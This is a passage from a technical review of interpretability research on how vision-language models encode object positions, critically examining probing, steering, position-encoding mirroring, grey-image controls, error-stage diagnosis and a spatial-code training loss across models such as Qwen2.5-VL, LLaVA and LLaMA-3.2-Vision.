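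The drop may overstate the encoder's share, because the replacement gives every object the code for the middle, which could mislead the model as well as deprive it of information. The 2-billion-parameter version of the same model fell to 19% on real objects, well below chance, which missing information alone would not explain.

Pixtral-12B, one of the five models in the study, does not fit the general account. Swapping strips affected its answers only in layers 8 to 17, the same layers in which its language model formed a code after the encoder's code was removed. Removing the encoder's code lowered Pixtral's accuracy on squares from 55% to 41% but raised it on coloured shapes from 55% to 78%. Its code seems to arise mainly in the language model, which may be why Pixtral was poor at the task from the start.

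The group also tested whether each code stores an object's place in the picture or its rank among the objects, by shifting the whole arrangement much as Assouel and colleagues did. When they swapped the encoder's tokens, the answers sometimes fitted place and sometimes rank, but when they swapped the language model's own code, almost all the answers fitted rank. Both kinds of information are therefore available to the object words, so it is still unclear which one a spatial ID stores.

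### Amplifying the encoder's code

If weak encoder codes cause errors, strengthening them should correct some. Kelly Cui and colleagues tried this on COCO photographs by adding the direction of a position probe to every visual token:

$$x_t \leftarrow x_t + \alpha_i\, w_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the probe's weight vector for direction $i$ and $\alpha_i$ sets the strength. A question counted as correct only if the model answered it correctly with the options in both orders, so chance was 25%. The intervention corrected 54.5% of the errors of Qwen2-VL-2B and 40.2% of those of Gemma-3-4B. Random directions corrected 13.1% and 9.6%.

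Those two figures are upper limits, because the researchers chose the best strength separately for each question, which requires knowing the answer. When they used one strength for all questions, chosen on the same errors, the rates were 42.6% and 26.8%. When they chose the strength on some errors and tested it on others, they corrected between 22% and 38% of the errors tested, depending on the model and on whether the question was horizontal or vertical.

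The main figures also leave out the questions the models had answered correctly, on the assumption that those answers would stay correct under the intervention. A supplementary test applied the intervention to all 440 questions at a strength of 6 and compared it with prompting the model to reason step by step.

| | Accuracy | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B, unchanged | 60.0% | | |
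| with amplification | 70.9% | 36.9% | 6.4% |
| with step-by-step prompt | 75.2% | 65.3% | 18.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B, unchanged | 52.7% | | |
| with amplification | 53.6% | 22.6% | 18.5% |
| with step-by-step prompt | 46.4% | 35.6% | 44.0% |

In Gemma, amplification corrected about 47 answers but made about 43 correct ones wrong, a net gain of only about four. It did improve Qwen2-VL-2B, but the step-by-step prompt improved that model more and required no access to the activations. Across seven tests of other abilities, amplification also lowered scores by up to five points. The two larger Qwen models answered nearly all of these spatial questions correctly without amplification, leaving only 11 and 6 errors to correct.

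It is unclear why the method works when it does. The formula adds the same vector to every token, so it doesn't change the difference between a token on the left and one on the right. Any benefit must come from later, nonlinear steps. A probe for left and right corrected 33% of the vertical errors in Qwen2-VL-2B, nearly as many as a probe for above and below (35%). Kelly Cui and colleagues take this as a sign of a shared code for "first" and "second". It could equally mean that the added vector helps the model in some way that has little to do with either axis, though its direction must matter, since random directions corrected only 2% of the same errors.

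### Mirroring only the position encoding

Enhao Cui and colleagues intervened one step earlier, on the encoder's position encoding. In a picture $W$ patches wide, they gave the patch in column $w$ the encoding for column $W-1-w$ and left every pixel in place. For each question, they then compared the model's answer with its answer when the picture itself was flipped.

On the left–right questions of CV-Bench, the models' answers after the edit matched their answers for the flipped picture on 93.2% of questions in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 89.6% in Qwen3-VL-4B and 84.3% in InternVL3-2B. Without the edit, they matched only 6 to 20% of the time. The edit changed few answers about up and down. When the researchers did the reverse, flipping the pixels and turning the encodings back, 76 to 91% of answers moved away from those for the flipped picture.

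Enhao Cui and colleagues point out that the encoder's design makes much of this predictable. A patch's location enters the encoder almost only through the encoding, so giving each patch the encoding of its mirrored column comes close to moving it there. The answer would therefore be expected to follow at least partly, and the experiment measures how completely it does.

Their controls weaken the result further. On a question with two options, any disturbance that changes the answer produces the flipped-image answer. The researchers therefore also rearranged the encodings in ways that do not mirror them. Shifting all columns by half the width of the picture reversed 78 to 84% of the answers that had been correct for both the original and the flipped picture. However, this shift is a poor control because it swaps the left and right halves, which also reverses the order of two objects in different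 halves.

Random rearrangements better separate the effect of the objects' order from the effect of disruption. The researchers could locate both objects in about 60% of the usual questions, and for these they compared rearrangements that kept the objects' order with those that reversed it. Rearrangements that kept the order still changed 19 to 50% of the answers, those that reversed it changed 60 to 74%, and the full mirror changed 84 to 96%. These ranges include the half-width shift. With random rearrangements alone, reversing the order changed answers 19 to 31 percentage points more often than keeping it, in all four models. So the objects' order in the encoding influences the answer, but a good part of the headline figure reflects disruption.

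A bias toward one answer can also look like an effect of mirroring. Qwen2.5-VL-3B reached 87.5% agreement, but it was already biased toward "left". Under the mirrored encoding, all of its original "right" answers changed to "left", while only 62% of its "left" answers changed to "right". Part of its result therefore comes from this bias.

What'sUp allows a stricter test because its questions have four options, so a disrupted model can also answer "on" or "under". Mirroring changed practically all the left–right answers that had been correct for both versions of the picture, and moved 72 to 95% of them to the opposite side. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the other 28% became "on" or "under". Of the answers that changed in Qwen3-VL-4B, 91% moved to the opposite side with mirroring, compared with only 3 to 12% with random rearrangements. Mirroring therefore has a directional effect, although the size of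 that effect on two-option questions is uncertain.

Mirroring the language model's own position numbers for the visual tokens changed at most 2.8% of the left–right answers. This is weak evidence in Qwen2.5-VL, where the edit changes no rotation by more than 0.0062 radians. In InternVL3-2B, the edit changes the rotations by 0.32 radians on average but still had almost no effect, and changing the order in which the tokens enter the language model also made little difference. After the researchers removed the encoder's column encoding, only 47 answers in one model and 44 in another stayed correct for both versions of the picture, and mirroring both the position numbers and the token order reversed about 30% of them. This is consistent with the backup that Kelly Cui's group found.

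Mirroring the rotations in only the last of the 32 encoder layers changed 68% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's left–right answers, compared with 89% for mirroring them in all the layers. This result did not follow from the design of the encoder.

### How far the accounts conflict

The code that Kelly Cui's group calls secondary is one that the language model builds on the objects' visual tokens. Kang and colleagues also place their spatial IDs in the language model, but on the object words, so the two accounts need not conflict. In the derivation that Kang and colleagues offer, attention copies the spatial IDs from the encoder's position encoding. The object words can therefore carry the information to the answer without being its source. The position-encoding experiments support the beginning of that route, since changing the encoding changes the answer. They do not show that the change passes through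 the object words, because Enhao Cui's group looked only at the answers.

In the experiments of Kang and colleagues, the visual tokens stop affecting the answer after the middle layers, while in Qwen2-VL-7B Kelly Cui's strips affect it until layer 24. The questions may explain this difference. "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?" names both objects, so the model can store each object's position at the word for it. A prompt about the square to the left of the green one does not name that square, so the model has to return to the visual tokens to find it.

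Another of Kelly Cui's experiments fits this explanation. Her group copied the last token's activation from a run with different colours and a different direction in the prompt. In layers 20 to 22, this made the model name the colour at the other run's *place*, and from layer 23 it named the other run's colour. Assouel and colleagues also found that place came before colour in Qwen2-VL. If the explanation is right, the codes at object words are most useful for diagnosing questions that name both objects. Swapping strips in the same model while asking Kang's kind of question could test this.

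### Replacing the picture with grey

Most of this evidence is about left and right. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) also examined height and depth in *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, using a control called the blank-image test. They replaced the picture with a plain grey one of the same size, kept the question the same, and checked whether the result changed.

The questions come from ViewSpatial-Bench and ask where one object is relative to another from the camera's point of view. There are 518 questions about left and right, 376 about above and below, and 153 about front and back, each with two options. The probe reads the activation of the token at which the model gives its answer. The results below are for the main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

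| | Probe accuracy | Answers, real picture | Answers, grey picture | Steering gain, real / grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left–right | 84.9% | 82.4% | 49.4% | +3 / about 0 |
| Height | 94.1% | 58.5% | 59.6% | +21 / +19 |
| Depth | 77.2% | 31.4% | 45.1% | none / about 0 |

On left–right questions, accuracy falls to chance without the image, as it should, so the answers must have come from the image. On depth questions, accuracy is below chance with the image and improves without it. The model evidently uses something in the image but derives the wrong answer from it.

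Steering improved the model's answers about height, but not by strengthening information from the image. The probe reads height best of the three, yet the model's answers are hardly better than chance, which suggests that it holds information that it doesn't use. When Liao and colleagues steered along the height direction in layers 20 to 24, accuracy rose from 59% to 79% while left–right accuracy hardly changed. The same intervention in layers 2 to 6 had no effect. However, steering with the grey picture raised accuracy by 19 points, nearly as much as the 21 points with the real one. A researcher with only a probe and steering would have wrongly concluded that the intervention recovered a hidden ability without training.

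Liao and colleagues explain the height answers as a default to "above". They calculate that the model is right on about 99% of the questions where "above" is correct and on about 40% of the others. That averages to 70% with the grey picture, whereas a model that always said "above" would average 50%, so a fixed default can't fully explain the answers. Steering adds another 12 points, which brings the average to about 82% with no visual information. Much of the answer must come from the wording of the questions, presumably from the names of the objects.

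The probe's 94% score could also come from the wording, or from information in the picture that the model encodes but doesn't use. Liao and colleagues use the grey picture to test the answers and the steering gain, but neither test shows where the probe's score comes from. Training and testing the probe on activations from grey pictures would show whether it comes from the wording or the picture.

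Equal accuracy with and without the picture also does not prove that the picture has no influence, because it could make some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong. Enhao Cui's group ran a grey-picture test on CV-Bench and selected the up–down answers that matched those for the grey picture and did not change when the group mirrored the height encoding. Between 20 and 53% of these answers still changed when the group flipped the actual picture. Although this was a different benchmark, the result is a reason to compare individual answers as well as overall accuracy.

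A model might fail on a grey rectangle because the input is unusual, so Liao and colleagues repeated the test with a black picture, random noise, a picture with its patches scrambled, and a real photograph from another question. The photograph is the best of these controls because it is an ordinary picture that just doesn't match the question. With it, accuracy averaged over the two answers was 50.7% for left–right, 68.6% for height and 45.7% for depth, close to the grey-picture results. Results with the scrambled picture agreed less well. Height accuracy fell to 60.5%, from 69.8% with the question's own picture, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the image plays no part.

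The main text states that the steering strength was chosen on separate validation questions, but the appendix states that it was varied on the evaluation set itself and describes choosing it on held-out questions as the correct procedure. Tuning on the evaluation set could have inflated the 21-point gain. It matters less for the comparison between the real and the grey picture, since both used the same strength.

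The spatial IDs of Kang and colleagues are less exposed to this problem because they come from pictures in which the object moves while the question stays the same, so the names of the objects cannot produce them. The two runs in mirror swapping also differ only in the picture. But Liao's height direction comes from questions about different objects, where "above" and "below" can go with different names. Steering results are more vulnerable, whichever vector the researcher adds. Liao and colleagues stop at four standard deviations because at six the added vector reaches about 65% of the activation's length and over-steers the model. The vectors in Kang's test were several times longer than the activation, though they were added to a different token.

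### Other models and other questions

Liao and colleagues repeated the test on 13 more models, extending the overall range to 2 to 27 billion parameters. In all but the very weak SmolVLM, left–right answers depended on the picture and height answers mostly did not. The claim that depth is inverted in every capable model is stronger than the results support. As model size increased, accuracy on depth fell from 38% to 31% and then 28% in InternVL3, but in Gemma-3 it went from 53% to 43% and then 46%. On 153 questions, 46% is not clearly below chance.

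The kind of question matters at least as much as the model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gets front and back wrong on ViewSpatial-Bench, but it uses the picture to answer correctly about "in front of" and "behind" on What'sUp and about which object is closer to the camera on 3DSRBench. Its answers about "on" and "under" in tabletop scenes also depend on the picture. So "height is a prior" and "depth is inverted" are true only for particular kinds of question.

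Liao and colleagues suspect that the model learned a different convention for "front" from the one the benchmark uses. When they rephrased the options as "closer" and "farther", accuracy stayed low, at 32.7%. That rules out a simple confusion over the words, but not a mismatch in the labels. If the benchmark uses "front" for whatever lies farther along the camera's line of sight, then replacing "front" with "closer" would label the farther object "closer". The model would then be judging depth correctly but marked wrong, which would also explain its success on 3DSRBench.

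### Attempts to correct depth

Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers a two-option question wrongly so often that always reversing its answer would give about 69% accuracy. Liao and colleagues looked for a change to the activations that would have the same effect, and compared nine methods, from rescaling to small trained edits.

On this model, pushing the activations either way along the depth direction never raised accuracy above about 47%. The intervention could cancel the misleading signal but could not turn it into a correct one. A small trained LoRA-style edit gained 43 points. Qwen3-VL-8B was easier to correct. Rotating part of its activation by 180 degrees, which reverses that part, raised accuracy from 21% to 77% without training. Over three runs, the rotation gained 49 points on average and a trained edit gained 55. Here, too, reversing every answer would have scored 79%, so a reversed signal can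 explain the rotation's gain without supposing that the model perceived depth any better.

The other models responded less. Rotation gained 14 points in LLaVA-OneVision and 8 points, or about 12 of the 153 questions, in InternVL3-8B. In InternVL3-2B and Pixtral-12B, no method did more than suppress the wrong signal. Liao and colleagues treat the simplest method that works in a model as a measure of how that model arranges its depth code. That is plausible for the extreme cases, but with so many methods and so few questions, the order of the models in between could easily change on a new sample.

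Even the successful corrections could introduce new errors. Qwen2.5-VL-7B already answers depth questions correctly on What'sUp and 3DSRBench, so an edit that reverses its depth signal everywhere would presumably make those answers wrong.

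## Finding the stage at which a wrong answer arises

Getting front and back wrong on most questions is a regular fault, but most errors are less regular. A model may place a dog correctly in one photograph and wrongly in the next, and the cause can't be determined from its answers. Kang and colleagues propose using the spatial code to determine whether such errors come from the vision encoder, from the transfer of position to the object words, or from the layers that turn those words' codes into an answer.

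They applied it to LLaVA-1.5 7B and LLaMA-3.2-Vision 11B, which made enough errors on COCO-Spatial to study. They first sorted each model's written answers, counting an answer as right if it contained only the correct relation and wrong if it contained only the opposite one. They discarded answers that contained both or neither, so the diagnosis covers only clear mistakes.

### Comparing the code with the true positions

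If the last stage is at fault, the codes at the object words should be about as accurate when the answer is wrong as when it is right. To check this, Kang and colleagues put the vertical and horizontal axes side by side in a matrix $V = [v, h]$ and keep the part of the object word's activation $\phi^{(o)}$ that lies along them:

$$\Delta^{(o)}_{\text{ext}} \approx V V^{\top} \phi^{(o)}.$$

The component along $h$, scaled to the grid, gives the column $i_{\text{ext}}$ in which the code places the object. For a question about objects $o$ and $\tilde o$, they then compare the horizontal gap in the code with the true one:

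$$\text{deviation} = \epsilon_{\text{ext}} - \epsilon_{\text{gt}}, \qquad \epsilon_{\text{gt}} = i^{(o)}_{\text{gt}} - i^{(\tilde o)}_{\text{gt}}, \qquad \epsilon_{\text{ext}} = i^{(o)}_{\text{ext}} - i^{(\tilde o)}_{\text{ext}}.$$

Suppose the dog is in column 3 and the cat in column 0, but the codes put the dog at 1.5 and the cat at 1.8. The true gap is 3 and the gap in the codes is −0.3, so the deviation is −0.3 − 3 = −3.3. The codes have the two animals in the wrong order by a small margin.

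Kang and colleagues write that a negative value means that the codes oppose the truth. For this to hold, each pair has to be ordered so that the true gap is positive. If the question names the cat first, the true gap is −3, the gap in the code is 0.3, and the same mistake gives a deviation of +3.3. Even then, the deviation can be negative when the codes have the animals in the right order. Codes of 2.0 for the dog and 0.5 for the cat have a gap of 1.5 instead of 3, so the deviation is −1.5. With a true gap of 3, the codes reverse the order only if the deviation is below −3.

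In both models, the deviations tended to be more negative for wrong answers than for right ones. A Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether values in one group tend to rank above those in another, confirmed the difference. Codes that only compress every distance would not easily produce this result, because compression makes the deviations most negative for widely separated objects, which are presumably the easier questions. Kang and colleagues conclude that the last stage followed the codes it received and that the error arose earlier.

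A shift between two distributions is weak evidence for that conclusion. With hundreds of questions in each group, even a small shift can be statistically significant, and the codes could still be correctly ordered for most of the wrong answers. Comparing the share of wrong answers with reversed codes to the same share among right answers would be more informative. If codes were reversed in 70% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, the last stage would account for few of the errors. If the shares were 30% and 20%, most errors would need another explanation.

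A correlation between wrong codes and wrong answers also doesn't prove that the codes cause the errors. A learned expectation that lamps stand to the left of sofas might make the codes wrong and, by a separate route, the answer too. Steering shows that the codes can influence the answer, but in LLaVA-1.5 7B it reversed fewer than half of the answers, so many must also depend on something else. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this and mention that false expectations in the last layers could add further errors.

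### Blurring the object and its surroundings

A wrong code at the word "dog" can mean that the encoder missed the dog, or that the encoder found it and the word picked up the wrong position. To separate the two, Kang and colleagues blur the photograph. They make one copy with a blur over the object's box and four copies with a blur over some other region that touches neither object. Writing $P$ for the probability of the correct answer, they compute

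$$\text{sensitivity} = \bigl(P - P_{\text{object}}\bigr) - \bigl(P - \min_r P_r\bigr),$$

where $P_{\text{object}}$ is the probability after blurring the object and $P_r$ the probability after blurring region $r$. The first $P$ cancels the second, which leaves $\min_r P_r - P_{\text{object}}$. If blurring the dog lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.5 and the most harmful of the other blurs lowers it to 0.7, the sensitivity is 0.2. A negative value means that a blur somewhere else did more damage than the blur over the dog.

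The paper gives two conflicting versions of the rule for interpreting the result. In the first, the encoder is the likely source of the error if blurring the object matters for the wrong answers but not for the right ones. In the second, the encoder is the source if blurring the object matters for the right answers while the wrong ones depend more on other regions. The analysis follows the second version, which makes more sense because a model that has mistaken a cushion for the dog should be affected by a blur over the cushion.

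In LLaVA, sensitivity was lower for wrong answers than for right ones, and Kang and colleagues attribute the errors to its vision encoder. In LLaMA, sensitivity did not differ between right and wrong answers, so they attribute the errors to the transfer of information from the image to the words. They suggest that LLaVA's ready-made encoder never learned to pick out small objects, while the encoder that LLaMA's makers trained themselves may be less well matched to text. They call these conclusions preliminary and don't claim that one component causes all of a model's errors.

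The conclusion about LLaVA is less secure than the histogram suggests, because the formula tracks the probability of the *correct* answer, which is already low when the model is wrong. For example, the encoder might find the dog perfectly, but the model might then swap the positions of the dog and the cat and give the correct answer a probability of only 0.2. Blurring the dog removes the evidence that misled the model, so it guesses, and the probability rises to 0.5. Blurring the curtains changes nothing. The sensitivity is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, which counts as poor object detection even though the model depended entirely on the dog. Measuring the absolute change in probability would avoid this error.

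Comparing one blur with the worst of four also introduces a bias. If all five blurs only added random noise, the object's blur would be the most harmful one time in five, and the other 80% of the values would be negative. This bias matters because it is probably larger for uncertain wrong answers than for right ones, since a small disturbance to the logits moves a probability of 0.35 about two and a half times as far as one of 0.9. LLaMA's two groups came out alike, so neither effect is inevitable, but the two could explain part of the difference in LLaVA.

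Even a clean result would leave another explanation open. The encoder might represent the dog correctly in the patches where it is, while the word "dog" attends to the cushion. Blurring the cushion would then change the answer, but the fault would lie in the language model's attention. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) reports evidence of this sort of problem. Highlighting the image regions that the deeper layers attend to and masking others raised accuracy in several model families, including LLaVA, without any training. This should not have helped if the encoder had lost the information.

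### Inserting the correct code

To test causation, which the correlation can't establish, Kang and colleagues put the correct spatial ID into each object word and measured whether accuracy rose above the unmodified model's. They tried eight layers in LLaVA and ten in LLaMA. For the early layers, where the words don't yet hold a usable position, they used IDs from the layer where the code is clearest (layer 12 in LLaVA and layer 17 in LLaMA).

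In LLaVA, insertion at layer 1 raised accuracy by 13.4%, and insertion in the middle and later layers had little effect. In LLaMA, insertion in the earliest layers had almost no effect, and insertion in the layers just before the transfer raised accuracy by about 1%. LLaMA may have gained so little because it was already more accurate on these pictures.

The gain in LLaVA supports the view that its later layers can use a correct spatial code. Kang and colleagues also read it as a sign that the encoder had been supplying bad positions. However, placing a code directly on the word "dog" bypasses both the encoder and the transfer of positions to object words, so it would help whichever of them had introduced the error. To test the encoder separately, researchers would have to correct the visual tokens and leave the object words unchanged, much as Kelly Cui's group did when they amplified the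 encoder's code in Qwen2-VL and Gemma.

It is also odd that the gain comes from adding a position at layer 1. If wrong codes at the object words in the middle layers cause the wrong answers, a correction should work best in those layers, where steering also works best. Adding a position at layer 1 may help the word "dog" attend to the right patches in later layers. LLaVA's weakness would then be in its attention rather than its encoder. This is a guess, and only an experiment on the attention weights could support it.

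The test also used synthetic pictures like those the IDs came from, whereas the errors being diagnosed were on photographs. A more direct test would use only photographs that the model got wrong, insert the correct codes, and count how many answers become correct. It would then compare that count with the count after inserting a random vector of the same length.

### Reading the encoder directly

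None of these steps examines the encoder's own output. Other groups have examined it and mostly find that it contains more information than the model's answers reveal. In *Response Wide Shut?*, for instance, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) train probes on the encoder, the projector and the language model's output, and compare the probes' results with the model's answers.

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) contains the most thorough comparison on visual tasks. (The BLINK benchmark is by a different Fu.) The paper tests four vision encoders, both alone and inside a VLM that joins each one to the language model Vicuna v1.5. It describes each encoder's weights as the same in both settings, so any difference in results must come from what follows the encoder.

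In one task, the depth-order part of CV-Bench, the model has to judge which of two boxed objects is closer. To get an answer from the encoder alone, Fu and colleagues trained a network on top of it to predict a depth map, then compared the average depth inside the two boxes. Another task shows a dot in one picture and four lettered dots in a second picture of the same scene, and asks which of the four marks the same point. For this task, they picked the dot whose patch vector was most similar to the first dot's, which required no training.

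| Encoder | Depth, encoder alone | Depth, VLM | Depth, VLM with blank image | Matching, encoder alone | Matching, VLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% | 81.9% | 17.0% |
| ImageNet-trained | 87.0% | 64.0% | 59.3% | 71.9% | 28.7% |
| CLIP | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% | 53.2% | 18.1% |
| SigLIP | 84.0% | 66.3% | 61.2% | 63.2% | 24.6% |

Chance is 50% for depth and 25% for matching. With CLIP, the kind of encoder that LLaVA-1.5 uses, the picture added half a percentage point to the VLM's accuracy on depth. The CLIP model got 37.7% of the depth questions wrong, and the readout from its encoder got 14.8% wrong. Even if the model also failed every question that the readout failed, the encoder's output was good enough to answer at least 61% of the questions the model got wrong.

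Fu and colleagues then looked for the stage at which the information is lost. They applied the same readouts to the visual tokens after the projector and after each layer of the language model, and found little loss until the final layer, where performance on a few tasks dropped sharply. The wording of the prompt was not the cause either, since accuracy barely changed when they trained up to ten extra vectors to put before the question. Finally, they fine-tuned the encoder, the projector and the language model separately, each with 16.7 million trainable parameters and 5,000 examples per task. Training the language model helped most on nearly every task. In the matching tasks, it also increased attention to the marked dots, while training the other two parts did not do so consistently.

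That last finding fits the suspicion that LLaVA's words attend to the wrong patches. But the depth comparison favours the encoder, because its readout is a specialist network trained for ten epochs on depth maps, while the VLM is a generalist answering in words. So a fairly large gap between them is expected. The matching results are harder to dismiss, because the encoder's score there involved no extra training.

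### Scatter plots and a model tested twice

*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues, 2025) studies LLaMA-3.2 11B, one of the two models that Kang and colleagues diagnosed, along with LLaVA-OneVision 7B and InternVL3 14B. The models answer questions about scatter plots with 1 to 16 coloured shapes at whole-number coordinates from 0 to 8. Each question is about a count, a position, a distance, an extreme point or a mean.

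The models often began by listing the coordinates of the points, and these lists became less accurate as the plots became more crowded. LLaMA got 91% of the coordinates right in the simplest plots and 20% in crowded ones. When Tartaglini and colleagues supplied the true coordinates in the prompt, LLaMA and LLaVA-OneVision became substantially more accurate, whereas asking the models to work from their own lists helped little or lowered accuracy. Supplying the true coordinates follows the same logic as inserting a correct code, but does so in text. The improvement suggests that the models' later reasoning was mostly sound, though they still made mistakes with perfect coordinates.

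To find where the position information was lost, Tartaglini and colleagues trained a probe for each of the 16 combinations of shape and colour to predict the coordinates, and tested it on pairs of coordinates absent from its training pictures. The probes reached 100% accuracy in the vision encoders of all three models. Since they were correct on every test picture, the encoders had the positions for the wrongly answered pictures too, so there is no need to compare right and wrong answers here. In LLaMA's language model, probe accuracy climbed gradually from layer to layer but never returned to the encoder's level. In LLaVA-OneVision's, it dropped sharply and stayed low, and in that of InternVL3, the best of the three at listing coordinates, it stayed fairly high.

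LLaVA places visual tokens before the question, whereas LLaMA uses cross-attention layers to pass information from the encoder's output to the text tokens. The probe's accuracy jumped after the first of these layers. Two groups using different images and methods thus locate LLaMA's error between the encoder and the text tokens, which makes this the best supported of the diagnoses. However, the language model may store information in a form that a linear probe can't read, so a drop in the probe's accuracy doesn't prove that the information is gone, as Tartaglini and colleagues note about their own probes.

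Giving all three models the true coordinates made them worse at questions about a whole cloud of points, such as whether two variables are strongly correlated. A long list of numbers is a poor way to judge a correlation. So when supplying a correct code fails to help, or even hurts, the model may still have lacked the right information.

### Codes that do not reach the answer

Wang and Xu examine the last stage, and their results cast doubt on its faithfulness under some prompts. They ask a model which quarter of the picture an object is in, shift the internal representation of the object word towards another quarter, and count how often the answer changes to match. When the prompt asked for only a letter, the shift had almost no effect in roughly the first eight layers of any of their ten models. In the models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the shift worked best around layers 8 to 16.

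With "Let's think step by step" added to the prompt, the same shift at the object word changed almost no answers in eight of the ten models. A prompt that asked the model to describe where it saw the object restored the effect in all ten. The code at the word was the same kind of vector each time, so whether it can change the immediate answer depends on the prompt.

The spatial code can still affect the answer when a model reasons step by step. In InternVL3-8B, the shift raised the logit of the target letter, but not enough to make it the top choice. When three models with reasonable step-by-step accuracy wrote out their full reasoning, the same intervention lowered their accuracy by 13 to 16 points. The code can evidently affect the answer by influencing the text that the model writes first. In several models, a shift at the last token of the prompt also changed the answer in deeper layers,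 where a shift at the object word no longer had an effect.

Wang and Xu assume that the models encode position and test only whether an inserted code has an effect. They don't compare the natural codes behind right and wrong answers, so we can't tell from their results what share of errors arises in the last stage. Janus-Pro shows that a strong response to an inserted code need not change accuracy. It had the largest response of any model when they compared the logits of the option letters, yet steering left its accuracy unchanged when it generated text.

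### What could explain the disagreement

Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different models. Despite their similar names, LLaVA-OneVision and LLaVA-1.5 have different encoders and language models, and Wang and Xu tested neither of the models that Kang and colleagues diagnosed. The real conflict is over LLaVA-1.5, because Fu and colleagues tested a closely related CLIP model with the same type of encoder, a Vicuna language model and LLaVA's training data. However, they describe training only the projector. A language model that never adapted to visual tokens would be unusually bad at using them, so errors would be more likely to arise in the later stages. But Fu and colleagues saw similar drops in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers trained the encoder together with the rest of the model.

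More importantly, the tasks differ in how hard it is to find the objects. On COCO-Spatial, the model has to find a named object in a cluttered photograph. In the depth test of Fu and colleagues, a box marks each object, and the readout from the encoder uses those boxes, so no search is needed. The scatter plots have bright shapes on a white background, which are easy to find. If LLaVA's encoder is bad at spotting half-hidden handbags, as Kang and colleagues believe, neither the depth test nor the scatter plots could reveal it.

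Studies also draw the boundaries between stages differently. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) divides errors into only two kinds: those where the model failed to encode the evidence, and those where it encoded the evidence but did not use it. It estimates that the second kind makes up 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's, with lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0% after allowing for mistakes by the probe. A faulty transfer and a faulty last stage would both count as "unused". The questions are about colour, material and shape, so the shares may not carry over to position. But the probe also traces evidence for the object itself, and the 84.4% figure would be hard to explain if LLaVA had usually failed to detect the object.

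Probes err in the other direction because they are trained on labelled examples of exactly the task at hand, so "the encoder has the information" often means only that a trained probe can extract it. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026), a study of comparisons between images, repeats the warning that probes need a blank-image test. *Sophon* (2026), which also places the fault at the readout, ran a related check on its probes by deleting the answer options from the prompt.

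Stages can also compensate for each other's faults. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) reports that, in three models with CLIP encoders, the language model largely recovered performance after the researchers weakened the visual representations. A mediocre encoder may therefore cause many errors in one VLM and none in another. A wrong answer may require both a vague visual token and a language model that fails to clarify it. In that case, repairing either fault could correct the answer, so neither is the sole cause of the error.

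The missing experiment for LLaVA-1.5 is fairly simple. A researcher could train a probe on the encoder's patches to locate named objects in ordinary photographs, then apply it to the COCO-Spatial questions that the model got wrong. If the probe usually found the objects, the fault would lie after the encoder, whatever the blurring test suggested. The experiment should use the prompt that produced the errors, because the model may go wrong at different stages on the same photograph depending on whether it answers at once or reasons first.

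## Turning the code into a training loss

Kang and colleagues concluded that LLaVA and LLaMA gave wrong answers because the codes at the object words were wrong. If so, an obvious remedy is to correct the codes during training and let the later layers use them. Two groups have tried this with an auxiliary loss. Kang's group gives the object word a target vector for each place in the picture. Wang and Gao penalise the model when objects that are close together in the scene have very different codes, without setting a target for any single object.

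### A target vector for the object word

Kang and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on synthetic pictures like those from which they had extracted the spatial IDs. Each batch holds 15 pictures of the same object in different places. For each picture they take the object word's activation at layer 11 and subtract the batch average, which leaves the model's current spatial ID for that place, $\hat\Delta$. The loss compares this with the correct ID, $\Delta$. They describe it only as cosine similarity, but the values they report fit

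$$L_{\text{code}} = 1 - \frac{\hat\Delta^{\top}\Delta}{\lVert\hat\Delta\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert},$$

which is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The paper does not give the weight $\lambda$ of this loss.

The number 15 probably comes from the 4 by 4 grid, where the second object takes one cell and leaves 15 for the first. The correct IDs are presumably the universal ones from the model before training. If so, the loss trains each object's code to match the average code for its cell, which should make the code more consistent but can't improve on that average.

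Cosine similarity ignores length, but the length of a spatial ID matters. In an ideal grid measured from the centre, the columns and rows lie at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, so the IDs for the cells (−1.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, −0.5) point in the same direction. If the dog is in the first cell and the cat in the second, the dog is further left, but a model that swapped their codes would have a loss of zero. Real IDs seem to have a third component for distance from the centre, so the loss probably separates such cells a little. The squared distance between the two vectors would separate them properly.

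Kang and colleagues trained only the MLPs in the last six blocks of the vision encoder and froze the rest of the model. (An MLP is the part of a block that processes each patch's vector separately.) The attention that brings position to the object word doesn't change, so training can improve the code only by changing the visual tokens the encoder produces.

### From 85% to 91%

The control run used the answer loss alone. Kang and colleagues tested both runs on COCO-Spatial photographs at five points in training:

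| Training steps | 0 | 800 | 1,600 | 2,400 | 3,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer loss, control | 3.30 | 0.05 | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| Answer loss, with code loss | 2.71 | 0.04 | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| Code loss | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Accuracy, control | 77% | 83% | 84% | 85% | 85% |
| Accuracy, with code loss | 77% | 83% | 84% | 88% | 91% |

If the code loss is one minus the cosine, the average cosine between the codes and their targets rose from 0.25 to 0.67, so they still did not match closely at the end of training.

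The two runs have the same accuracy for the first 1,600 steps and separate only afterwards, although Kang and colleagues write that the extra loss helps the model "generalize faster". The answer loss may explain the later gap. A value below 0.01 means the model gives the correct word a probability of about 99% or more on the synthetic pictures, so the answers hardly change the weights any further. The control run gains only one more point. In the other run, the code loss is still 0.41 and the encoder keeps changing.

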